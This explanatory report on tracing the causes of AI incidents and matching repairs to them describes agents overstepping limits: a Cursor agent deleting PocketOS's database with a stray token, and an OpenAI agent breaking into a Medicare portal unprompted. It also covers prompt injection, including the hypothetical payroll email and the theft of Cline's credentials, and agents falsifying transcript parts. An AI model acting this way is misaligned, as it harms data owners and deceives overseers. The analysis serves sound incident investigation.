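In the payroll case, the system factors might be a prompt that said "deal with the day's mail" without specifying whose requests to follow, and software that didn't filter the email. The contextual factors are the email and the excessive file access. The cognitive error is one of understanding if the model misidentified the stranger as someone entitled to make the request, and one of decision-making if it correctly identified the stranger as unauthorized but still prioritized the wrong instruction.

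An investigation should trace causes beyond the model's error. In May 2025, Grok began raising an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. An investigator who looked only for a reasoning error might have found that the model was following its prompt.

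The framework's list of factors has no heading for the deployer's management. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) covers this. It is the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and treats an accident as a failure of control. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), investigators have used it on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, among others. It has five steps:

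1. Define the system, the loss, and the rule that should have prevented it. Here the rule might be that payroll data leaves only with the payroll manager's approval.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get. The developer controls the model and its defaults, the administrator controls the permissions, and managers oversee the administrator.
3. For each controller, find out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
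4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or two parties each relying on the other.
5. Recommend changes.

Suppose the interviews in step three show that the administrator left the folders open because the developer advertised a filter for hostile email. The developer had set the filter loosely because it expected administrators to restrict the folders. The fault tree would show the missed email and the open folders as separate events, while CAST would show that each existed partly because of the other.

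CAST avoids blame by design, which probably makes the administrator more willing to talk. But *AUDITA* (2026) points out that liability, insurance and regulation also require an account of who was responsible and to what degree. It proposes using the same certified record for both purposes.

The boundary chosen in step one can decide the result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its boundary, and a very detailed analysis can make people forget what lies outside it. If the company draws the boundary around its own network, nobody will ask why the developer's filter was loose. The paper also leaves open whether Leveson's approach transfers to AI systems, which often learn from examples instead of following written procedures. Investigators may have no reliable way to ask a model why something seemed reasonable, as they can with an administrator.

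### Where to stop

Every cause has earlier causes. The company bought the assistant because the office was short of staff, and it was short of staff because of last year's budget. Critics of "root cause" analysis therefore argue that the "root" is just where the investigator chose to stop, often at the first person who could be blamed.

There is evidence that experts do choose differently. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked the steps they thought caused the failure in 289 logs of AI agents working in teams. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

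No cause is the root in any absolute sense, as the objection says, but an investigation has to end, and a written rule is a better reason to stop than fatigue or convenience. Researchers who study failed agent tasks already use such rules. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one of its examples, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent retrieved the right table, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists, and the final answer was five instead of six. The rule selects the comparison, because the table was right and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

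Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule and identify the point where failure became inevitable. If a later checker was supposed to catch the mistake but missed it, that point is the checker's step.

Applying the two rules to the same log can lead to different causes. Suppose a clerk had to approve the assistant's outgoing mail and approved the payroll email. The cause is the model's decision to obey the stranger under Deng and colleagues' rule, but the clerk's approval under Chen and colleagues' rule. Blaming the clerk's approval is fair only if the approval screen showed the clerk what was being sent and where.

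Agreement may improve when everyone uses the same rule. Chen and colleagues' annotators shared a rule, and their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible component on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In and colleagues deliberately gave their specialists no such guidance. The two studies used different measures and logs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

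Both rules pick a step from the log, so neither could pick the administrator's decision, months earlier, to open the shared drive. An incident investigation needs a broader rule. A reasonable one is to trace causes back until investigators reach a decision that someone could have made differently with what they knew at the time, where a different choice would have prevented the harm or made it much less likely. Opening the drive probably qualifies, but last year's budget doesn't, because two more clerks would hardly have kept the file inside the company. If the evidence runs out before investigators reach such a decision, they should state in the report where it ran out.

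An investigator who follows this rule can still stop too early, at an individual who is convenient to blame. One check is to ask whether another competent administrator, with the same guide and settings screen, would probably have done the same. If so, the investigator should go on to examine the guide and the screen.

A report can also trace causes to more than one stopping point. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that different questions about the same action can need different traces. The staff want to know why an email assistant could open their bank details, while the developer wants to know why the model obeyed the instruction. The report should state which question each answer addresses.

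### Letting a program find the cause

Agent logs can run to thousands of steps, so people have tried to automate this work. An early attempt, Mylius's *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, was a four-week course project from 2024 that used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. Later researchers have measured how often such programs are right.

| Test | Correct component or agent | Correct step |
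|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failed runs with full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, when the program could also rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues' best result on Who&When, 184 failed runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues' best result on Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row looks much better partly because researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting errors into runs, so there is a known answer to find, which real incidents seldom have. Deng and colleagues' program was also much worse at naming the kind of error (at most 41% correct) than at finding the error.

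On Who&When, the best program picked the wrong step almost half the time, but it came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs, so it is useful for deciding where to start reading. Good logs also help. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system descriptions, accuracy in picking the right step fell from 30% to 17%.

In and colleagues think scores in earlier tests were low largely because the tests accepted only one answer. They recommend combining the answers of models from different families. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a tool that reports a primary cause, any secondary causes and a confidence level. A confidence level is useful only if someone has checked it against failures with known causes.

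These accuracy figures come from tasks such as web research and software repair. They don't show whether a program could distinguish an outsider's attack from an employee's misuse, so an investigator shouldn't leave that decision to a program.

### Replaying the incident with one factor changed

People and programs that only read a log can see what happened before the harm, but not what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example of how this misleads. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the labelled test tasks placed the attack in responses from online services. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% arrived that way, which makes such responses look especially dangerous to anyone who doesn't know how the tests were set up. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and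 Nijkamp couldn't tell whether the route mattered.

Their remedy is to restore the system to a moment before the failure, change one thing in what the agent sees, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change, which could work as follows in the payroll case:

- *Repair the history.* Delete the stranger's instruction and leave the rest of the mail alone.
- *Change the source.* Keep the same words, but present them as the employee's own request.
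- *Use a placebo.* Replace the instruction with harmless text of the same length.
- *Insert the suspected cause.* Add the instruction to an ordinary day's mail.

If the file leaves only when the stranger's instruction is present, the email is a cause. To test whether the permission is also a cause, the investigator keeps the email and removes access to the payroll folder. Both tests should use dummy data and a mail system that can't reach the outside world.

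Since agents vary from run to run, each condition needs many replays. If the email causes a leak in a share *r* of runs, the chance that *n* independent replays all show nothing is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 10%, 20 quiet replays would happen by luck about 12% of the time. It takes 29 to bring that below 5%.

The replay must also match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test system at 24 points and restored each one from an identical copy. Five restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position of the random-number generator that determined when a tool failed. Once they restored that as well, all 24 points matched. A script, not a language model, controlled the actions in this test, and the final results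 never differed, so the effect on a real investigation is unknown. The mismatch is still a good reason to run an unchanged replay first and compare it with the original log.

Memory causes another problem. Suppose the assistant had read the hostile email in March and saved a note that a certain address belonged to the company's accountants. If the investigator deletes the email but not the note, the assistant will still send the file, and the model will seem to have acted on its own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook poisoned shared memory for misalignment in the model.

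Ezell and colleagues explain that a reconstruction may need the same model version, surrounding software and settings such as the random seed. A customer rarely has all of these, so the developer may have to run the replay, even though it has an interest in the result. The customer should at least choose the conditions and receive every run, including failed ones. Gruber and Hilgert observe that complete inputs don't guarantee a unique explanation of what an agent did, so even a perfect replay may leave several possible explanations.

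### A second opinion, without the first one's answer

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows why a second investigator should label the incident without seeing the first one's label. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated the same 10 incidents, using the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for legal risk, on a version of kappa that treats near misses leniently. Agreement on causes could be better or worse, and ten incidents is a tiny sample.

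MIT also tested eight language models against the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five of MIT's classification schemes, but only after MIT had improved the model's instructions using the same ten incidents. A model could provide an extra set of labels at low cost, though matching the two reviewers is a low standard because they often disagreed.

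The second investigator should ideally not know the outcome either. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator who knows about the payroll leak will probably see the open folder as an obvious danger. A fairer test is to give a colleague the settings and emails as they stood the day before the leak, mixed with those of a few other software accounts, and ask which ones look risky.

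The report should then give a confidence level for each link in the explanation, because calling the whole report "high confidence" can hide a weak link. Suppose, with invented figures, that the investigator is 95% sure the model read the email before it acted, 85% sure the email caused the sending, and 60% sure the company deliberately chose the open folder. If these judgements are independent, the whole account has only about a 48% chance of being right, even though its first two parts are strong.

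The report should also state what evidence would reverse each part of the finding. The finding about the email would no longer hold if the mail server's records showed that the message arrived after the file had left, or if the file left just as often in replays without the email. The finding of a deliberate choice would no longer hold if someone found an older approval limited to the invoices folder. Writing this down helps readers judge new evidence, and an investigator who can't think of anything that would change a finding has probably not tested it.

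### Who names the cause, and what they gain

The first public explanation of an incident usually comes from a party with something to lose. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses from the organisations responsible, but only five were official statements the organisations had made unprompted. The rest were reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or replies to journalists and regulators.

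Those replies often blamed a user or another company. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said customers could tailor it to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of running AI-written articles by invented authors, its publisher said a supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. Either explanation may be true, but each company blamed something just outside its responsibility, much as Amazon did when it attributed the Cost Explorer interruption to "user error".

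Richards and colleagues found that official statements promised improvement without describing what the company had learned or would do differently. Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted people online, but when the company had harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

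In the payroll case, the developer benefits from a finding that the company's settings were too open, because that would mean its product worked. The company would prefer a finding of compromise, which makes it a victim, or of a fault in the model, which makes the developer responsible. The staff whose bank details leaked will probably never find the outsider, so a finding against the company or the developer is more useful to them. A security firm that sells protection against attacks has a reason to find an attack. Insurers also have an interest. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider excluding some losses caused by failures at AI model suppliers, and under such a policy the company could lose its cover if the investigation finds that the model failed.

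The person operating the system often has the least power in the dispute. Richards and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's research on how people blame the human operator of an automated system even when that person had little control over it. They also found an exception in the coverage of a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked police car. Reporters pointed out that it was the third reported crash of this kind with an emergency vehicle, and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system. A single crash is easy to blame on a careless driver, but similar crashes with different drivers make the product a more likely shared cause. An investigator can likewise ask the developer whether other customers' assistants have sent out files they shouldn't have.

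An interested party can still be right, and it may hold evidence that nobody else has, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls for a protocol that would let a victim send details of an agent's actions to the agent's developer, so that the developer could quickly trace them to the session responsible.

Until something like that exists, a report should state who paid for the investigation, who set its scope, who ran the replays and which records each party withheld. It should also include the other parties' objections. If the developer blames the folders and the company blames the model, the fault tree shows that both were necessary for the incident, so neither party can cite the other's failure to keep its own out of the findings.

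## Matching the repair to the cause

Blocking the hostile email, changing the model's response or narrowing the permissions would each have prevented the payroll leak. The three repairs may not be equally good, though, because the company also wants to prevent future leaks, many of which will have other causes.

An incident's label tends to determine which repair gets funded. If the label is wrong, that repair may still help, but it leaves a hazard in place.

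| Label | Repair it suggests | Hazard left behind if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Shut the intruder out, replace credentials, filter hostile text | Permissions stay wide, so an ordinary mistake can still send the payroll file out |
| Misuse | Discipline or ban the user, refuse similar requests | The next user can do the same with one plain sentence |
| Designed permissiveness | Choose narrower settings, add an approval step | An intruder keeps a working credential and does whatever the new settings allow |
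| Misconfiguration | Return the setting to what the company intended | The company did intend it, so its other systems probably have the same setting |
| Agent overreach | Change the model or its instructions | An outsider wrote the instruction and can reword it |

Some repairs address more than one cause. The peer review that Amazon added after the Kiro interruption could catch a bad change from an agent, an engineer or an intruder, while the address check that Meta promised after the Instagram takeovers deals with only one defect.

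### A year of leaks from the payroll assistant

Some arithmetic shows how much the choice can matter. All the figures here are assumed. Suppose strangers send the payroll assistant 1,000 hostile emails a year and it obeys 2% of them, or 20. In half of those cases its permissions are wide enough for a file to leave, which gives 10 leaks. Staff also give it 50,000 ordinary tasks. It picks the wrong file in 0.02% of them, or 10 times a year, and half of those files get out, which adds 5 leaks. In symbols:

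leaks = *s* × (*H* × *o* + *T* × *w*)

*H* is the number of hostile emails, and *o* is the share of them that the assistant obeys. *T* is the number of ordinary tasks, and *w* is the share in which the assistant picks the wrong file. *s* is the share of these errors that the permissions let through.

| Repair | Leaks from hostile emails | Leaks from ordinary mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 15 |
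| A filter that halves obedience | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Permissions that let 5% through instead of 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The filter changes only *o*, so even a perfect one would leave the 5 leaks from ordinary mistakes. Permissions change *s*, which multiplies everything else, and they prevent more leaks than a perfect filter once *s* falls below about 17%. A company that had classified its first leak as a compromise would probably have bought the filter. It would then have had 10 leaks the next year, half of them with no attacker involved.

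The 5% may be too low for hostile emails, because an attacker who finds the payroll folder closed can ask for something that is still open. Clumsy mistakes don't involve this kind of workaround. Even if the new permissions let through 25% of the hostile instructions that the assistant obeyed, the total would be 5.5 leaks, which is still better than the filter.

### When the filter is the better choice

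Narrowing permissions is the better repair only if the company can narrow them a lot. An accountancy firm can't restrict its assistant to familiar addresses if the assistant sends tax files to new clients every day. If the firm could reduce *s* only from 50% to 40%, it would still have 12 leaks, compared with 10 if it used the filter. With these figures, the two repairs leave the same number of leaks when *s* is one third.

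Narrow permissions also block useful work. If they block 2% of ordinary tasks, and a clerk needs ten minutes to do each blocked task by hand, that is 1,000 tasks and about 167 hours a year, or roughly 12 hours for each of the 13.5 leaks prevented. That is well worth the time if the files hold salaries and bank details, but not if they hold last season's price list. The company could avoid most of the extra work by restricting only the payroll folder. A broad restriction may not last anyway, because staff who run into it several times a day will ask for exceptions.

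A filter is also the better repair when the assistant could do the harm using only the permissions it needs. For example, a hostile email might get it to tell a regular customer to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. The narrower permissions would not stop that message, because the customer's address is on the approved list and no file leaves the company.

### The PocketOS deletion

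The same choice arises, with real companies on each side, in the case of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm whose database a Cursor agent deleted in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the firm's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the events of Friday 24 April 2026. Crane writes that the agent was working in *staging*, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. In an unrelated file, it found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups stored with the volume. On Saturday people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

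Public databases describe the cause differently. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database also mentions the token's broad permissions. Someone who read only the OECD entry would try to repair the model.

**The agent's behaviour.** Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were both meant to prevent actions like this. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands to *git*, a program that keeps versions of code. It didn't cover deleting a storage volume, so a clearer rule would have been worth writing. Crane objects that any such rule is advice the model might ignore, and that enforcement has to be in the systems the agent calls. That seems right for an action nobody can undo.

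There is still a case for repairing the agent's behaviour, because an agent that won't use a key nobody gave it is safer with every hosting company, including those that still delete data at once. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, and its *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, goes too far when it says that the model "didn't fail" and that the architecture was to blame. An agent that uses a stray key to delete something nobody mentioned has overreached, however bad the architecture around it.

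Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company offered narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, but that "the path of least resistance" led customers to the broadest.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, and Crane also wanted limits on what they could do. A token confined to staging would have saved the database. But if the web domains belonged to the live system, PocketOS would have needed a token for that system. Unless Railway also limited what that token could do there, the agent could have used it to delete the same volume.

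For Railway, the lack of a delay on some deletions is better described as designed permissiveness than as a missing check. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the same command to Railway's *API*, the interface that software uses, got no such delay. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said at first that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which would suggest a missing check. But in *Postgress volume lost*, an older thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

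Railway changed this rule within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, and gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delayed the deletion of backups and had recovered all of PocketOS's data. By then, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup. The recovery apparently relied on Railway's off-site disaster backups, so the most helpful measure was already in place before the incident.

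| Company | What it controlled | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | No change announced, as far as is publicly known |
| Cursor | The agent's software and standing instructions | No change announced, as far as is publicly known |
| PocketOS | Where the token was kept, and any backups held elsewhere | Its setup, according to ServiceNow, which gives no details |
| Railway | Tokens, deletion and backups | A 48-hour delay for volumes and a delay for backups; a promise to look again at how customers choose a token |

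The 48-hour delay covers more causes than the other repairs. It works the same way whether the command comes from an agent, a faulty script, a tired engineer or a thief, and it inconveniences legitimate users very little. It is a good first choice even for an investigator who can't decide between the labels.

The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion before it runs out, though. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and Crane noticed at once. A firm that closed at five on Friday and opened at nine on Monday would find the loss 64 hours later, after the delay had run out. The delay also doesn't help if an agent copies the data to a stranger or overwrites records inside a database without deleting the volume.

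Some of Railway's later features address part of this. *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) describes commands that restore a database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago, while keeping the damaged version. Two weeks later, *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced isolated machines for running coding agents. Customers can connect those machines to their live databases, so how isolated an agent is will again depend on a setting.

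Outside advisers have mostly recommended repairs to the systems around the model as well. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) suggests treating agents as privileged accounts, putting hard limits on what they can do, isolating backups and basing approval requirements on an action's impact. To check whether such repairs have worked, ServiceNow sensibly proposes showing that the same behaviour by the agent would now be stopped. PocketOS could run this test with a dummy volume and a copy of the old token.

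### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI made its first repair to Grok on a much narrower diagnosis. After the chatbot's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to its prompt. According to the statement that VentureBeat reproduces, somebody made the change on 14 May at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a different problem in February too.

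The repairs fitted that diagnosis. IT-Online reports that xAI would publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Somebody had bypassed the existing review. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI didn't explain how that person had the access to do so or why nobody noticed at first, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would prevent another bypass.

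Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI had made the changes itself. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend, the company told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. According to Maginative, late on 7 July xAI also updated code that ran before Grok answered.

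xAI named that update as the root cause. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it said that the update had been active for 16 hours, and that "deprecated code" (code due for retirement) had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. It removed the code and reorganised the system.

The May diagnosis explains very little about how the July failure started. Reviewers who check whether somebody approved a change will pass one that the company wants. Publishing the prompts helped a bit, since reporters could read the new instruction, but it didn't stop xAI from adding it. The monitoring team doesn't seem to have made the response faster. The July update ran for 16 hours, while heise online reports that the May problem lasted a few hours.

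The two failures seem to share a weakness. In both, a small change to the text or code around the model changed Grok's answers for all users at once, and apparently no test caught this beforehand. If xAI had diagnosed this weakness in May, it might have tested each new version with a few hundred provocative questions and released it to a small group first. Such a test doesn't depend on who made the change or whether it was authorised. It could have missed the July problem if the questions didn't include threads of extremist posts for Grok to read, but it would have had a much better chance of catching it than a stricter approval form.

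xAI's May repair may have worked as intended, since nobody has shown that an unauthorised change contributed to the July incident. The repair was necessary because a company has to stop its staff from changing a chatbot's politics without authorisation, but it was too narrow.

xAI's July diagnosis has a similar problem. The company said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Maginative quotes Musk writing on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to balance Grok's politics through its prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If Musk was right, removing the old code took away a trigger and left a model that the next trigger could set off.

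Another trigger soon appeared. On 15 July, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and given that as its answer. The old code could not have caused this new fault because it had already been removed. xAI changed the prompt again and published the new wording.

xAI could find out how much each July change contributed by replaying the same conversations four times: with both the old code and the "politically incorrect" instruction, with only one of them, with only the other, and with neither. If the antisemitic replies needed both, the finding would be a mistake (the code) combined with a deliberate permission (the instruction), and removing the code alone would have left half the cause for somebody to reuse.

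### Narrowing permissions while an intruder is still inside

The payroll arithmetic was based on the assumption that nobody had already broken in. If somebody has broken in, narrower permissions limit what the intruder can do but don't remove the intruder, who then has time to look for a way around the new limits.

Something close to this happened at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025 the company began using an AI model to sort users' problem reports. A researcher, Adnan Khan, warned Cline about a flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February. According to Snyk's timeline, Cline fixed the flaw within 30 minutes, said the next day that it had replaced its credentials, and replaced them again a day later after a report that some might still work. It missed one token, which somebody used on 17 February to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

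The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the unknown actor reportedly obtained publishing credentials through prompt injection against the AI model that sorted the reports. Snyk also lists suspicious faults in Cline's overnight jobs from 31 January to 3 February, so an attacker may have had the token before the fix. Whoever held the token could have published something much worse, but the damage was mild because the false version only added OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to users' machines. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, shows that Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

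Trivy, a widely used security scanner, isn't an AI system, but it had a more serious version of the same problem. Aqua Security, the company behind it, says attackers exploited a misconfiguration in late February 2026 and took a privileged token. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all of them, and the attackers published a malicious release on 19 March. Mondoo adds that the replacement took several days, during which an intruder with one working token could have collected the new credentials.

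Neither case is a pure example of the error, since both companies knew they needed to replace credentials. But they show how easily a repair can close the entry point and still leave someone with a working credential. One common reason is that creating a new credential doesn't always cancel the old one. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns customers of the database company Prisma about this. The investigator should therefore try each old credential and confirm that it fails.

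Even that may not be enough. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway itself. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers replaced the stolen credential that evening, restricted what the affected servers could reach, and let customers resume building software. The engineers didn't know the intruder had already copied Railway's internal code, which made it much easier to find other ways in. The next morning they had to halt customers' builds again, and they got the intruder out about two hours later. By then the intruder had obtained secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. According to TechRadar (2026), thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 of AI use.

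Full containment is disruptive. Railway cancelled every user's session and token, and it didn't restore builds for all customers until late on 22 October, more than two days after it had discovered the intruder. A company wouldn't want to cause that much disruption if the problem turned out to be a bad default. But the payroll assistant has only one account and a handful of keys, and replacing them all might take an afternoon. Even if the investigator puts the chance of a stolen credential at only a few per cent, the company should replace them first and then decide which folders the assistant needs.

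## Reporting duties, liability and policy after a wrong label

A company that replaces a key unnecessarily loses an afternoon, but a wrong label can do much more harm outside the company, because regulators, courts, insurers and legislators may act on it before anyone corrects it.

### Which incidents someone has to report

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report certain AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare what triggers each duty. Data-breach law is older and applies whether or not an AI system was involved. The table uses the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the example.

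| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | December 2027 or later, in practice |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
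| New York's RAISE Act | The same, since New York adopted California's definition | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | A breach of security that exposes personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 25 May 2018 |

The first date is an inference. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and amendments have postponed the requirements for those systems. Until those requirements take effect, the article has little to apply to. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Taiwanese news report *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*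 (葉, 2026).

### When the system worked as designed

The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The definition doesn't require a malfunction, so a system that works exactly as designed can still cause a serious incident. Suppose an employer sets a hiring tool to reject anyone with a year's career gap, and the tool turns away people who had been ill or had children. Nothing malfunctioned, but the employer may well have infringed equality law, which is one of the four harms. The payroll leak would probably fall outside Article 73 because an assistant for office email isn't normally a high-risk system.

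SB 53 depends much more on the label. Its definition of an incident covers four cases: someone gains access to a model's weights, causing injury or death; a catastrophic risk materialises; the developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death; or a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

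Suppose a frontier model causes one death. If the model overreached, the developer lost control of it and has 15 days to report. If the model did what its developer had chosen to allow, the developer can say that it never lost control, and one death is far short of a catastrophe, so the death might go unreported. The developer is also the first to decide which description is right.

The part about deception is the only one that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's July test was designed to elicit hacking, but METR's investigators found that some agents had also falsified small parts of their transcripts. The exclusion might therefore not cover those edits, though it's debatable whether they were aimed at OpenAI's monitoring or showed any greater risk of catastrophe.

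Under the GDPR, a company has to notify the regulator of a breach of security. In the open-settings version of the payroll story, the company could argue that there was no breach, because the assistant's settings allowed it to give the former contractor the file. Regulators probably wouldn't accept this, since they treat an email sent to the wrong person as a breach. A company that says it meant to allow the disclosure also has to explain its legal basis for sharing salary data, and the GDPR separately requires default settings that limit who can see personal data.

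Meta filed breach notices over the Instagram takeovers while maintaining that its support tool had worked as intended. This is more sensible than waiting to settle on a cause, since a company that waits will usually miss a 72-hour deadline. A company can report what data was exposed and to whom before it knows why, and the GDPR lets it send the details in stages.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows how much a label can delay a warning even when nobody hides anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

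| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had written its record by 12 August, so it knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, then took about 36 hours to notice the email because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public.

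The email accurately described a "security vulnerability" in the portal and stated that an OpenAI model had used it to read parts of internal files. The agency's staff treated the email as a bug report. They spent several days confirming that the flaw was real and worked on closing it. For the rest of the government, the important news was that an American company's agent had already broken in without anyone instructing it to, and a team that validates bug reports isn't well placed to recognize the importance of that.

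The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. It also finds that uncertainty over whether the incident was novel kept officials from considering its wider implications early. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" but describes the company's later engagement as constructive. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

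The laws in the table and Australia's equivalent of the GDPR's duty probably would not have required a report. Nobody was hurt. Data-breach law protects personal information, and Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

A reporting deadline would have helped only with the middle stage. Under a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been due on 27 August and been 14 days late. But such deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To shorten that first stage, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run, or to review the logs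 within a set time.

### What Australia did next

On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

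The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government's proposal is firmer. It would require developers to report incidents involving their systems, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

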